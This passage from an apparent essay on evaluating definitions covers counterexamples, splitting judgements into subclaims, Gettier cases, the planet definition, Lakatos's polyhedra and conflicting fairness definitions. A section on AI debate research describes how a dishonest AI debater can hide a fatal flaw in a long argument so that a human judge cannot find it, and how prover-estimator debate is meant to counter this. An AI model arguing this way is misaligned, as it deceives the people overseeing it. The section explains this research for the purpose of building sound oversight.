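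GPT-5.5 also wrongly rejected about 20% of the correct programs in that set, and Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly rejected about 32%. The older Opus sometimes made the same kind of mistake with definitions. A programmer who doubts a rejection can ask for an input that breaks the program and run it. There is no similar test for whether make-believe is a game, so Opus can only give more arguments to someone who doubts it.

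Counterexamples help models repair programs, too. In *Curriculum proof repair with learned counterexamples* (2026), three models tried to repair 118 programs on which earlier attempts had failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 39% of them when a specially trained model supplied the counterexamples, and 31% when an untrained version of that model did. For the contest programs that Deng and colleagues studied, a written explanation of the fault generally helped more than the failing input, and giving the model both helped no more than the explanation alone.

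The same could be true of definitions. The unhappy poker player shows that "an activity done for fun" is wrong but not how to fix it. A model that sees only the case might add "or done professionally". A model that also reads "whether something is a game depends on the kind of activity, not on the mood of the person doing it" is more likely to find a repair that also covers bored children and reluctant parents. Drucker and Mahowald's models could have worked out this principle from the case, but too often they just added the exception.

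### When people disagree about the verdict

Experimental philosophers put cases like these to large numbers of people and count the answers. In 2001, Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich reported that American students from East Asian backgrounds were more likely than students from Western backgrounds to say that someone has knowledge in a Gettier case, in which a justified belief is true only by luck. Later studies mostly failed to find this difference, and people from several countries have tended to give the same verdict. So disagreement in one small group doesn't show that a case will divide everyone. Other experiments have found that people's verdicts on some harder cases depend on which case they read just before.

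When a model supplies the cases, it also chooses their order and wording, which can influence the judges. If five judges read the same ten cases in the same order, that order may sway them all in one direction. Shuffling the cases for each judge would help, as would having a second person rewrite them in neutral language. A judge could also ask the model for some clear instances and non-instances, to check that people who disagree about the hard cases at least agree about the easy ones.

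How she should treat a case that people still disagree about depends on what the definition is for. In a conceptual analysis, if four out of five academics say that make-believe without rules isn't a game, that is some evidence for a definition that excludes it, though five people is a small sample. If a larger and more varied group split evenly, usage would not settle the question, and the case would not be an objection to a definition that included it or to one that excluded it. The split might count against a definition that gave a firm answer, since people's concept of a game may be vague at that point. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that no set of conditions covers all games, which instead resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family. If he was right, a model will always be able to find another counterexample to a short definition of "game", and each repair will make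 the definition longer, as happened in the mixed chains.

In an explication, a disputed case is often the reason for writing a definition, as Eris was for the astronomers. A vote on Eris would only have confirmed that they disagreed. A school that wants to record accusations between students has to decide whether "You left the milk out again" counts as an accusation. The raters disagreed about how a definition of "accuse" handled that remark, so the school can't assume that its staff would all treat it the same way without a rule. Whether the rule should count the remark depends on what will happen to a student whose name goes in the record.

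## Splitting the judgement into smaller claims

A person who searches for counterexamples is still judging the whole definition at once. With decomposition, she instead checks subclaims such as "every fish is cold-blooded", or has a model check them, and then combines the answers. There are at least four ways to split the judgement.

### Four ways to split

Take "a fish is a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate" again, proposed for use in zoology.

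A judge can find things that a definition wrongly excludes by splitting it into clauses and asking whether each condition is necessary. For example, a definition of "fish" that includes "cold-blooded" wrongly excludes the opah, a large ocean fish that keeps its whole body warmer than the water. "Aquatic" may also be too strict, because mudskippers spend much of their time out of the water.

She can split the judgement by criterion, asking separately whether the definition is exact, simple, close to usage and fruitful. This definition is simple but not quite exact, because it doesn't say how much time an animal has to spend in water. Cooper and colleagues' seven-part rating splits the judgement of a criticism in a similar way.

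She can split the judgement by kind of animal, checking sharks, then eels, then amphibians, reptiles and mammals. When she gets to reptiles, she will probably think of sea turtles.

Finally, she can split by consequence, asking what else she would have to accept. A tadpole is a cold-blooded vertebrate that lives in water, so under this definition it is a fish. When it grows into a toad and moves onto land, it stops being one. A zoologist who expects an animal to stay in the same group all its life would not want that. (If a definition is formal, its consequences include theorems, which a computer can sometimes check.)

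The four methods turn up different faults, and each leaves something unchecked:

| Split | Example of a subclaim | What the judge still has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| By clause | Every fish is a vertebrate. | Any animal that meets all the conditions is a fish. |
| By criterion | The definition is exact. | No other criterion matters, and the scores are good enough for the purpose. |
| By kind of case | The definition sorts reptiles correctly. | The list includes every kind of animal that the definition might get wrong. |
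| By consequence | It is acceptable for tadpoles to be fish. | None of the consequences she didn't consider is unacceptable. |

### The coverage claim

Suppose a judge splits her assessment into subclaims S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ and finds that they are all true. To accept the definition for that reason, she needs one more premise:

*If S₁, S₂, …, Sₙ are all true, the definition is adequate.*

This is the coverage claim. It is about the definition as a whole, so she can't establish it by checking the parts more carefully. She can add more subclaims, but the longer list has its own coverage claim. For each split, the last column of the table gives the coverage claim's main assumption.

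Rejecting a definition requires a different premise, that an adequate definition would have passed the check this one failed. That premise is sometimes false, as the example of *piscis* and the whales showed, but the judge only has to decide whether one particular failure matters.

She can get some evidence for a coverage claim as she would for a critic, by trying her list of checks on definitions that experts have already rejected and counting how many pass. The list will look better than it is if some faults are so hard to see that experts have missed them too.

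### Knowledge as justified true belief

The proposal that knowledge is justified true belief shows how a definition can pass every check by clause and still be wrong. The three subclaims are:

- Truth is necessary. Nobody knows that the train leaves at noon if it actually leaves at one.
- Belief is necessary. Someone who doesn't believe that the train leaves at noon doesn't know that it does.
- Justification is necessary. Someone who guesses "noon" doesn't know when the train leaves, even if she is right.

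All three look sound, although philosophers have questioned some of them. Colin Radford argued in 1966 that a nervous student who keeps giving the right dates in a history quiz may know them even though he believes he is only guessing.

In 1963, Edmund Gettier published a three-page paper that attacked the definition without disputing any of the three. In one of his cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his pocket too. His conclusion is true, he believes it, and he has good reason to. But he is right only by luck, and most philosophers agree that he doesn't know it.

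The case refutes the coverage claim that any belief meeting all three conditions is knowledge. A judge who had approved the conditions one by one would have had no warning of this, and her three correct answers might even have made her more confident in a bad definition.

Splitting by kind of case could have exposed the fault in defining knowledge as justified true belief, if the list of kinds had included beliefs that are true by luck. But somebody has to think of that kind first, and few people defending such definitions had done so before 1963. A model might help more if the judge asks it to attack the coverage claim by finding a belief that is true and justified but isn't knowledge. She can then examine whatever case it produces.

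She would need to repeat this after every repair. One early suggested repair was to add a fourth condition, that the person's reasoning doesn't depend on anything false. This rules out Smith's case as knowledge, because he relied on the false belief that Jones would get the job. But in a case that Alvin Goldman published in 1976, Henry looks at a real barn and believes it is a barn, without realising that almost every other "barn" in the area is a painted front. His reasoning doesn't seem to depend on a falsehood, yet many philosophers think he doesn't know it is a barn. The fourth condition may well be necessary too, but the four together still don't seem to be sufficient.

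### Small errors add up

Even if the coverage claim is true, more subclaims mean more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge checks 20 subclaims and gets each one right 97% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that she gets them all right is about 54% (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). To raise that chance to 95%, she would need to be about 99.7% reliable on each subclaim.

These mistakes mostly lead her to reject good definitions. If she rejects a definition whenever any subclaim seems false, she will wrongly reject about 46% of definitions whose 20 subclaims are all true. She would accept a definition with one false subclaim only if she missed that one and correctly approved the other 19, which happens less than 2% of the time (0.03 × 0.97¹⁹ ≈ 0.017).

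She can fix most of this by looking again at any subclaim she thinks is false, and rejecting the definition only if she still thinks the subclaim is false. If the second look is just as reliable and is independent of the first, she will wrongly reject only about 2% of good definitions and accept about 6% of definitions with one false subclaim. In practice, she may well repeat her mistake. If she has misunderstood "aquatic", for example, she will probably get several subclaims wrong for the same reason and get them wrong again the next day. It would be better for someone else to take the second look.

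### Evidence on when splitting helps

The best evidence for splitting is that people overlook local mistakes when they judge something as a whole. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, studied datasets in which people had judged whether a summary was faithful to its source. A summary should fail if even one sentence is unsupported, but on two of the four datasets, people's verdicts consistently followed the average quality of the sentences more closely than the quality of the worst one. The other two datasets gave weaker evidence. The researchers also reread 78 sentences that five AI judges had all marked as unfaithful in summaries that people had approved, and confirmed that 61 were real errors. In an example from *CREDENCE* (2026), a biomedical claim had two true parts and one false one. A model called the claim supported when it checked the whole claim at once, but found the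 false part when it checked each part separately. Someone judging a definition with four good conditions and one bad one could make the same mistake, and checking each condition separately could help.

But checking the parts can also hide a fault in how they fit together. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) rearranged true statements about a story to suggest a false order of events. In one example, Mike was violent towards Amy, and she later broke up with him and went out with John. The rearranged version suggests that her outing with John provoked the violence. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100, GPT-4o mini scored 64 when it judged whole texts and 50 when it checked them fact by fact. The researchers' own method, which also checks the order of events, did better than other methods that split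 up the text. It adds a subclaim about how the parts relate, but somebody first had to know that order mattered. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, calls the evidence on splitting claims mixed and reports finding no rule to guarantee that splitting a claim preserves its truth.

The results with human judges are also mixed. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), a model divided each question into about nine parts, answered those it was confident about and sent roughly a fifth to people. On one dataset, this did better than either people or the AI alone. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when it divided the task, perhaps because they were mostly reviewing its work. On questions about different cultures, the AI had already answered 96% of the parts. Someone using a model to split up a definition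 should probably give her own answers before the model fills in any.

### A model that looks for conflicts

A model can help with splitting by consequence by pointing out when several things a person accepts don't fit together. Allen (2026), in *Elenchus*, describes a system that does this, three years after his version of Carnap's robot. An expert states what she accepts and what she denies about a topic. The model then proposes "tensions", which are sets of these statements that it thinks nobody can consistently hold. The expert has three options:

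- Accept the tension and withdraw one of the statements.
- Refine a statement so that the conflict disappears.
- Contest the tension, if she thinks there is no real conflict.

The system records which conflicts the expert agreed were real, so anyone can later see why she changed a statement. It also generates questions about anything her statements leave unclear. She always makes the final decision, so a false alarm from the model takes some of her time but doesn't change the result.

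Allen tested the system on 350 words of PROV-O, a web standard for recording where data came from and who has handled it. The passage defines three main concepts (entity, activity and agent) and some relations between them. The model extracted ten statements and generated seven challenges. The passage describes an entity as a thing with some fixed aspects, and one challenge was about what happens when an entity changes. Someone recording the history of a web page has to know whether an edited page is the same entity as before. The expert answered that it depends on the context. In reply to another challenge, the expert explained that activities last for some time, while events happen in an instant.

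Allen checked whether these questions were sensible by comparing them with a history of the standard that Luc Moreau and colleagues had reconstructed from 8,820 emails, 666 recorded issues and 152 teleconferences. Six of the seven challenges raised in the short conversation matched design problems that the standard's developers had faced.

It is less clear that the model would help someone who didn't already know the answers. The expert had co-edited this family of standards and would have known about most of these problems. The expert withdrew one statement during the conversation, but only after remembering that another document in the family dealt with the point. Allen says the case study tests whether the system can organise an expert's knowledge, not whether it can reveal problems the expert hadn't noticed. To test that, he suggests trying it with a less experienced person or an expert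 from a related field.

There are other reasons for caution about the six matches. The history lists 73 requirements, and some challenges matched several of them, so even a vague question might have matched something. The standard dates from 2013 and people have discussed it publicly, so the model's training data may have included some of the debates.

The system has no remedy for tensions that the model misses. Allen warns that these could leave gaps that neither the expert nor the model detects, because the expert is asked only about tensions the model finds. His follow-up check could miss such gaps too. He used a program to test whether the expert's answers to different challenges depended on one another, and it found no connection in any of 34 pairs. But the program could find only connections that the expert had already accepted, so it would have reported two answers as independent even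 if they conflicted and nobody had noticed.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Alignment researchers have studied for years whether people can judge hard things by splitting them up. In Paul Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by dividing it into easier ones for an AI to answer. Developers then train a new AI to give the answers that the person and the old AI reached together, and the person uses the new AI to tackle harder questions. Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, used the term *factored cognition* for the underlying idea that people can solve complex problems by working separately on small parts. It ran experiments to find out how far this is true.

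Debate is closely related, as Beth Barnes, who worked on it at OpenAI, explained on the podcast AXRP (2021). Two AIs split a claim into ever smaller parts until they reach one a person can judge. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from code review. One AI writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a certain function gives the wrong result. The two AIs trace the disagreement to one step, then to a library it uses, and finally to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the program.

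This works only if the honest AI can tell which part is wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal mistake that nobody could locate, which the paper calls the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it is prime and splits the claim into two parts:

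- It has no prime factor smaller than some number X.
- It has no prime factor larger than X (other than itself).

A computer can quickly show that the number is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters know that at least one part must be false. But they can't tell which without finding a factor, and nobody knows how to do that for a number this size. Splitting each part into smaller ranges leads to the same problem. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form. They found that the physics arguments were harder to tell apart from honest ones.

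In their recipe for a dishonest argument, the debater chooses a subclaim that is likely to be true if the desired answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. The subclaim has to be strong enough to support the answer and sound like something an honest debater might say. The debater repeats this until the false assumptions are enough to support the answer. An opponent who suspects a mistake can only say that each step has some small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest opponent would say the same about a sound argument. In one of their examples, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about individual steps to side with the honest debater, which they think is probably unreasonable.

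The same thing could happen with definitions. If we define a lie as a false statement made in order to deceive, someone could defend the definition by claiming it has no counterexample in business, none in politics, none between friends, and so on, just like the claims about ranges of numbers. An experienced philosopher might feel sure that such a short definition fails somewhere without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano point out that an expert can be justified in a belief without being able to write down an argument that a layperson could check. If the rules of the debate require the philosopher to identify the false claim, she will lose even when she is right that there is one.

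They also noticed a simpler trick, in which every subclaim is true but the subclaims together are misleading. In response, they let the debaters argue about whether the answers given so far support the conclusion. This is close to debating the coverage claim itself, so a judge would at least hear the arguments about it, though she would still have to decide whether it was true.

### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

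Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve the obfuscated arguments problem by removing the need to name the faulty part. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimate is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. At the last level, a human judges the subclaim. The prover earns rewards mainly for correctly saying which way the estimates are wrong.

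Suppose the prover's claim is false because one of its ten subclaims is false, but neither AI can tell which. The estimator can say that the whole claim is false and give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator's 90% is only slightly too low. If the prover uses the same trick again, the remaining error shrinks to about 1%. The prover therefore gains almost nothing from hiding the mistake.

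The drawback is that some correct arguments fail too. If a conclusion depends on all of ten subclaims being true, the estimator can cast doubt on it by slightly doubting each one. The prover can be sure of winning honestly only if it knows the answers to its subclaims and its argument is what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable. They measure stability with a number, ρ (rho). If each subclaim's probability of being wrong is at most ε, the conclusion's must be at most ρε, however the errors are combined.

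Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug are favourable, and the conclusion is that most are. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change this, so ρ = 4. If each study has at most a 3% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 12% chance of being wrong. But if a conclusion depends on 20 subclaims all being true, ρ is 20, and with the same 3% limit for each subclaim, the conclusion's chance of being wrong could be as high as 60%.

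The guarantees are mathematical and depend on these assumptions. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover even when the argument is unstable, using a similar amount of computation. The method is therefore cautious and rejects unstable arguments whether or not they are correct. According to the July 2026 version, an earlier version contained an error in the main theorem, which three additional authors found and fixed.

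*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler method, which gives a guarantee for each question instead of only on average. The opponent can win outright by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small mistakes. Otherwise it picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument. If the prover claims that two thirds of the relevant papers support a conclusion when most don't, then at least a quarter of the papers it counts as favourable must be misreported, and checking one of its favourable papers at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a misreported one. If the prover claims only that 50 out of 99 papers are favourable, one mistake could reverse the majority, so the opponent would have to check all 50. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do substantially better without further assumptions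 about how people judge.

Conceptual analyses are hard to defend under either method. An argument that an analysis handles every kind of case correctly depends on every subclaim, so someone defending a correct analysis could still lose. Explications should be easier to defend. If a zoologist is wrong about how "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate" classifies mudskippers, her mistake probably won't affect whether the definition is good enough for her work.

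But Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees at the start on a rule for combining the subclaims, and that people can easily verify that it gives the right answer. For the drug studies, the rule is a majority vote. An explication may have no agreed rule, because people with different purposes weigh Carnap's criteria differently.

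## Defects that appear only when a definition is used

A definition's fruitfulness depends on laws and theorems that may not exist yet, so a definition can pass every check its judges know how to make and still turn out badly years later. A better critic would have helped if the judges overlooked a fault they could have found at the time, but it might not have helped if no one could have detected the fault yet.

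### Overlooked faults and faults nobody could see

Whether a defect is statable or holistic depends on what people know at the time. It is statable if a short criticism or single case would let a competent judge confirm it then, even if nobody has thought of that criticism or case yet. Otherwise it is holistic.

To tell whether a judge overlooked a defect or could not yet have found it, we can ask whether the objection that eventually persuaded people could have persuaded her on the day she accepted the definition. Gettier published the case of Smith and the ten coins in 1963, but a philosopher who received it in 1900 would have needed no new facts to see that Smith's belief isn't knowledge. Philosophers had overlooked a defect they could have stated. By contrast, a zoologist who was told in 1700 that a concept would never appear in an interesting law couldn't have confirmed it, even if it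 was true.

A holistic defect can become statable as people learn more. Some defects in how a definition fits with other definitions can't be shown by any single case but can be shown by a short proof. These count as statable because a judge can check the proof. A defect that takes two hundred pages to prove is harder to classify. Proving it requires no new facts, but a judge with only an afternoon can't confirm it, so for her it is effectively holistic.

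### Barren concepts

Carnap's main example of fruitfulness is *piscis*, the concept that zoologists put in place of "fish". In *O explikaci* (1968), a Czech translation of the chapter that lists his criteria, Carnap explains that people once used "fish" for roughly any animal that lives in water, so they were right to call whales and seals fish. In his view, zoologists changed the rules of the language rather than refuting them, although facts they had discovered gave them a reason for the change. They could have chosen an equally exact concept that still included whales and seals.

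They preferred *piscis* because animals that live in water have little else in common, while the cold-blooded vertebrates among them that breathe through gills share many other properties. Zoologists can therefore make more general statements about the narrower group. (Brun's shortened version leaves out the gills.)

The old concept of fish was much less fruitful than *piscis*, but nobody could have discovered this by testing it on cases. "An animal that lives in water" is short and fairly clear, and it matches how people used the word. In a test against ordinary usage, every whale and seal would have counted in favour of the old definition and against *piscis*.

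Dutilh Novaes and Reck argue that explication inherently involves a tension between making a concept fruitful and keeping it close to ordinary usage. For people to learn something from a new concept that they couldn't learn from the old one, the two have to differ, and the gain comes from that difference.

They compare explications with simple formulas that predict outcomes. In one study that the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed in 1954, trained counsellors interviewed students for 45 minutes each and predicted their grades at the end of the year. A formula that used only the students' high school grades and one aptitude test was more accurate than 11 of the 14 counsellors. Such formulas show how a judge of definitions can go wrong, although they aren't definitions themselves. A judge who tested the formula against the counsellors' predictions would have seen every disagreement as an error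 in the formula. She would have had to wait for the students' actual grades to find out which predictions were right.

A critic could still have given zoologists some useful evidence by listing the general statements they already knew to be true of everything under *piscis* and comparing them with the much shorter list for "fish". Checking the subclaim that the animals under the new concept share many other properties would have given similar evidence. But both checks count only the laws people already know. Carnap writes that *piscis* "promised" to be more fruitful, so the zoologists were making a forecast.

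The opposite forecast, that a concept will never prove fruitful, is even harder to confirm. Greek geometers studied the ellipse about eighteen centuries before Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. Anyone who looked in the meantime for signs that the concept would appear in a law of astronomy would have found none.

### Cases that nobody planned for

A definition can also work well until a case arises that its authors never considered. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this possibility open texture. The phrase translates his German expression for the porosity of concepts, and *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) credits William Kneale with suggesting it.

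In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) say that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts settle whether the word applies. Waismann imagined an animal that seems to be a cat but grows to a gigantic size or comes back from the dead, and a substance that passes every chemical test for gold but gives off a new kind of radiation.

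He distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but we know where the doubt lies and can remove it by choosing a cutoff, such as 1.835 metres. We can't remove open texture this way because we don't know where the next doubt will come from. The word "mother" caused little trouble until medicine made it possible for one woman to produce the egg and another to carry the child. Shapiro and Roberts point out that speakers can respond by deciding the new cases, using the word in more than one sense, or coining new terms such as "gestational mother".

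A model could easily have generated this case in 1945. But if Waismann was right, the case would only have shown that a definition of "mother" gave no guidance there. It would not have been a counterexample, because the case had no right answer at that time. A definition that covered every such case would be too long to use.

In 1950, Waismann used "A planet is a heavenly body revolving round the sun" as a stock example of a definition. It excludes planets of other stars, which he had mentioned a year earlier. The definition that astronomers adopted in 2006 also applies only to bodies "in our Solar System" (IAU 2006). This limit was deliberate, since astronomers already knew of more than a hundred planets around other stars.

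The resolution also doesn't state how clear of other bodies a planet's neighbourhood has to be. Live Science's *Astronomers want to change how we define a planet — again* notes that asteroids regularly cross the paths of Earth and Jupiter. When an IAU commission wrote a working definition for planets of other stars in 2018, it used the Solar System's standard for the minimum size, so the new definition is vague in the same way.

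Astronomers could have stated most of these faults in 2006, and an AI critic would probably have told them little that was new. They were already attacking drafts with hypothetical cases. According to *Details Emerge on Plan to Demote Pluto*, one researcher objected to the first draft because our Moon might become a planet as it drifts away from Earth. Researchers had also published work on how to measure clearing. *Quantitative Criteria for Defining Planets* (Margot, Gladman and Yang, 2024) cites papers from 2002 and 2006 that had found a wide gap between bodies that dominate their orbits and bodies that don't.

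Margot and colleagues propose a measure called Π, which is a body's mass divided by the mass it would need to clear its orbit. If the mass *m* is in Earth masses and the distance *a* from the Sun is in multiples of Earth's distance, and the body has ten billion years to do the clearing, then

Π = 807 *m* / *a*^(9/8)

A body with Π above 1 can clear its orbit. Standard masses and distances give these approximate results:

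| Body | Mass (Earth = 1) | Distance (Earth = 1) | Π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 807 |
| Mars | 0.107 | 1.52 | 54 |
| Ceres | 0.00016 | 2.77 | 0.04 |
| Pluto | 0.0022 | 39.5 | 0.03 |

The measure describes a body's ability to clear its orbit, so a few stray asteroids don't count against Earth. Mars has the lowest value of the eight planets, but its value is still more than a thousand times that of Ceres, the highest of the other bodies that Margot and colleagues compared.

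Another problem is that astronomers often can't check whether an object is nearly round, as the definition requires. After about 600 sets of brightness measurements over 20 years, they still don't know the shape of Nereid, a moon of Neptune. Measuring the shapes of planets around other stars is far beyond any current or foreseeable technology. A judge who only read the definition might have thought the roundness condition clearer than the one about clearing the neighbourhood around an orbit.

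Margot and colleagues offer two replacements. One keeps close to the 2006 definition but makes clearing precise. The other, which *Classification and Nomenclature of Planets in the Mass-Radius Plane* (2025) quotes, has three conditions:

- The body orbits one or more stars, brown dwarfs (objects between planets and stars in mass) or stellar remnants.
- Its mass is more than 10²³ kg.
- Its mass is less than 13 times Jupiter's.

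The lower limit falls between the masses of Pluto and Mercury, so the list of eight planets doesn't change. But if astronomers found a body of 2 × 10²³ kg at 40 times Earth's distance from the Sun, it would be a planet under these conditions even though its Π would be only about 0.4, too low to clear its orbit. No such body is known in the Solar System. A model could invent one in seconds, but the judge would still have to decide whether mass or clearing an orbit matters more.

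The IAU has not adopted either proposal. According to UCLA's *IAU Response to Proposed Planet Definition Resolution*, the president of the relevant IAU division told Margot in February 2024 that the division would not bring the resolution to that year's General Assembly and wanted discussion and consensus first. The next assembly is in 2027, according to Laurel's Pluto Blog (2024), whose author opposes the current definition. In March 2026, Howells's *How do you define a planet?* still gave the 2006 wording as the official one. *The Minimum Mass of Planets, Dwarf Planets, and Planetary-scale Satellites* (2025) proposes a rival scheme with a separate category of "satellite planets" for large moons.

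Astronomers keep finding new objects that are hard to classify. National Geographic's *Qu’est-ce qu’une planète ?* describes a world nearly as big as Jupiter, reported in the summer of 2026, that circles a brown dwarf, which in turn circles a star. The astronomers who reported it weren't sure whether to call it a planet, a moon or something else. Someone could have imagined such a system in 2006, but the people voting on the definition of a planet in Prague that year had no reason to care how it handled one.

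### Concepts that proofs reshape

*Proofs and Refutations* (first published 1963–64), by the philosopher Imre Lakatos, describes how mathematicians changed the concept of a polyhedron while trying to prove a theorem about it. Leonhard Euler noticed in 1750 that if a solid with flat faces has V corners, E edges and F faces, then V − E + F = 2. A cube, for example, has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces.

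Augustin-Louis Cauchy published a proof in 1813, which works roughly like this:

1. Imagine that the surface is made of rubber. Remove one face and stretch the rest out flat. This reduces F by 1, so we have to show that V − E + F = 1 for the flat network.
2. Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total doesn't change.
3. Remove triangles one at a time from the outside. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or one corner, two edges and one face, so the total still doesn't change.
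4. Stop at the last triangle, which has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face. The total is 1.

Some solids don't fit Euler's formula, V − E + F = 2. A cube with a smaller cube-shaped cavity inside it has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so V − E + F = 4. Lakatos reports that Simon Lhuilier thought of this example after seeing crystals enclosed in other crystals in a mineral collection. For a picture frame, which has a hole all the way through, V − E + F = 0.

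One response was to declare that these objects had never been polyhedra and to tighten the definition to exclude them. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. He prefers going back to the proof to see where it fails. Step 1 fails for both the hollow cube and the picture frame, because neither surface can be stretched flat after losing one face. The theorem is therefore about polyhedra that *can* be stretched flat in this way, and mathematicians gained a new concept that nobody would have found by studying how people used the word "polyhedron". They later found a more general law that also covers the picture frame. A surface in one piece with *g* holes through it has V − E + F = 2 − 2*g*, as long as each face is a simple polygon without holes.

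Lakatos tells this story as a classroom dialogue and puts the real history in the footnotes, so the events look tidier than they were. The mathematics still shows how AI could have helped. A model could have generated the hollow cube long before Lhuilier, and a judge could have confirmed the count, but she could not have told from it whether to change the definition, restrict the theorem or ignore the case. The proof helped because each of its steps is a subclaim, and the hollow cube makes the first one false. This decomposition was not available until someone had a proof.

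Jamie Tappenden, who has written about what makes mathematical definitions fruitful, discusses an example in which no case could have helped at first. There are two ways to define a prime number:

- A whole number greater than 1 is prime if only 1 and the number itself divide it.
- A whole number greater than 1 is prime if, whenever it divides a product, it divides at least one of the numbers multiplied.

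Euclid already knew that a number that is prime by the first definition also meets the condition in the second. The two definitions classify every whole number the same way, so a search for cases that separate them would never have found one. A judge would reasonably have preferred the first because it is easier to understand.

In the nineteenth century, mathematicians needed to work with larger systems of numbers, such as those of the form *a* + *b*√−5, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers (including zero and negatives). In this system,

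6 = 2 × 3 = (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5)

None of these four factors can be broken down further, except in trivial ways such as multiplying by −1 twice. By the natural extension of the familiar definition, they are all prime, so 6 has two different prime factorisations. By the other definition, 2 isn't prime here, because it divides the product on the right but neither of the numbers in brackets. Richard Dedekind later recovered unique factorisation by working with certain sets of numbers, and he needed the definition about products to say which of those sets were prime.

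This example also limits what Dutilh Novaes and Reck can claim about mismatch. The more fruitful definition agreed with the old one about every number anybody had applied it to. So a judge can't find a fruitful definition simply by looking for one that departs from usage or one that follows it.

### Definitions that conflict with one another

Courts in parts of the United States use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined one such program, COMPAS, in a Florida county. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, the program had rated 45% of Black people and 23% of white people as higher risk. COMPAS's maker replied that people with the same rating reoffended at similar rates, whatever their race.

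Each side relied on a plausible definition of fairness. ProPublica wanted the program to make the same proportion of false accusations in each group, while the company wanted a high rating to mean the same thing in each group. A judge who considered these definitions separately might well have accepted both.

In invented figures for two groups of 100 people, the program misses the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and a "high risk" rating is equally reliable in both:

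| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People rated high risk | 40 | 16 |
| Of these, people who reoffend | 30 (75%) | 12 (75%) |
| Reoffenders the program misses | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |

The last row is unequal, and no adjustment can fix it while the two rows above stay the same. Alexandra Chouldechova explained why in a paper that she circulated in 2016 and published in 2017. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, R the share of high-risk ratings that turn out to be right, and M the share of reoffenders that the program misses. Then the share of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk rating is

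*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − R)/R × (1 − M)

The reoffenders that the program catches make up *p*(1 − M) of the group, and for each of them it wrongly flags (1 − R)/R other people. Multiplying these two quantities and dividing by 1 − *p*, the share who don't reoffend, gives the formula. If two groups have the same R and M but different *p*, the result must also differ, unless the program never flags anyone wrongly or catches no reoffenders.

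Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in 2016 for programs that give a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions. In each group, the share of people given a certain probability who reoffend should equal that probability. The average probability given to reoffenders should be the same in each group, and so should the average given to people who don't reoffend. All three conditions can hold only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the program predicts perfectly.

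No single defendant is a counterexample to any of these definitions, so a model that searched only for counterexamples would have found nothing. Judging each definition separately would have hidden the conflict, just as approving Hempel's principles one at a time hid the paradox of confirmation. But a critic given all the definitions together could have derived the conflict even if no court had ever used the program. In 1971, Richard Darlington had already pointed out similar conflicts between definitions of fair testing. Later researchers looked for this one because the dispute over COMPAS had made it matter.

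The proof shows that these definitions usually can't all be met at once, but it doesn't show which one to drop as a requirement for fairness. A court deciding whom to keep in jail may care most about people it would jail needlessly, while a charity deciding whom to offer extra support may care more about people it would miss. An AI critic could point out the conflict at the start, but the person judging the definitions would still need to know what the program was for to decide which requirement to drop.

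### Does use reveal faults or create them?

One view is that use only reveals faults that were there from the start. This fits a common philosophical view that words like "gold" refer to kinds of things in nature, whose boundaries scientists gradually discover. People once identified gold by the lines in its spectrum and now identify it by its atomic number, but on this view they were talking about the same thing all along. A definition that misclassifies a possible substance would therefore be wrong even before anyone found that substance. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* gives some support to this view by objecting that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions about what a word means from questions about what we know. Waismann's strange cat might leave us unsure only because we don't know enough about it.

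The fairness results and the 2006 vote are good evidence for this view. In both examples, people could have confirmed the fault with what they already knew. On this view, stronger critics should find more of the defects that now look holistic.

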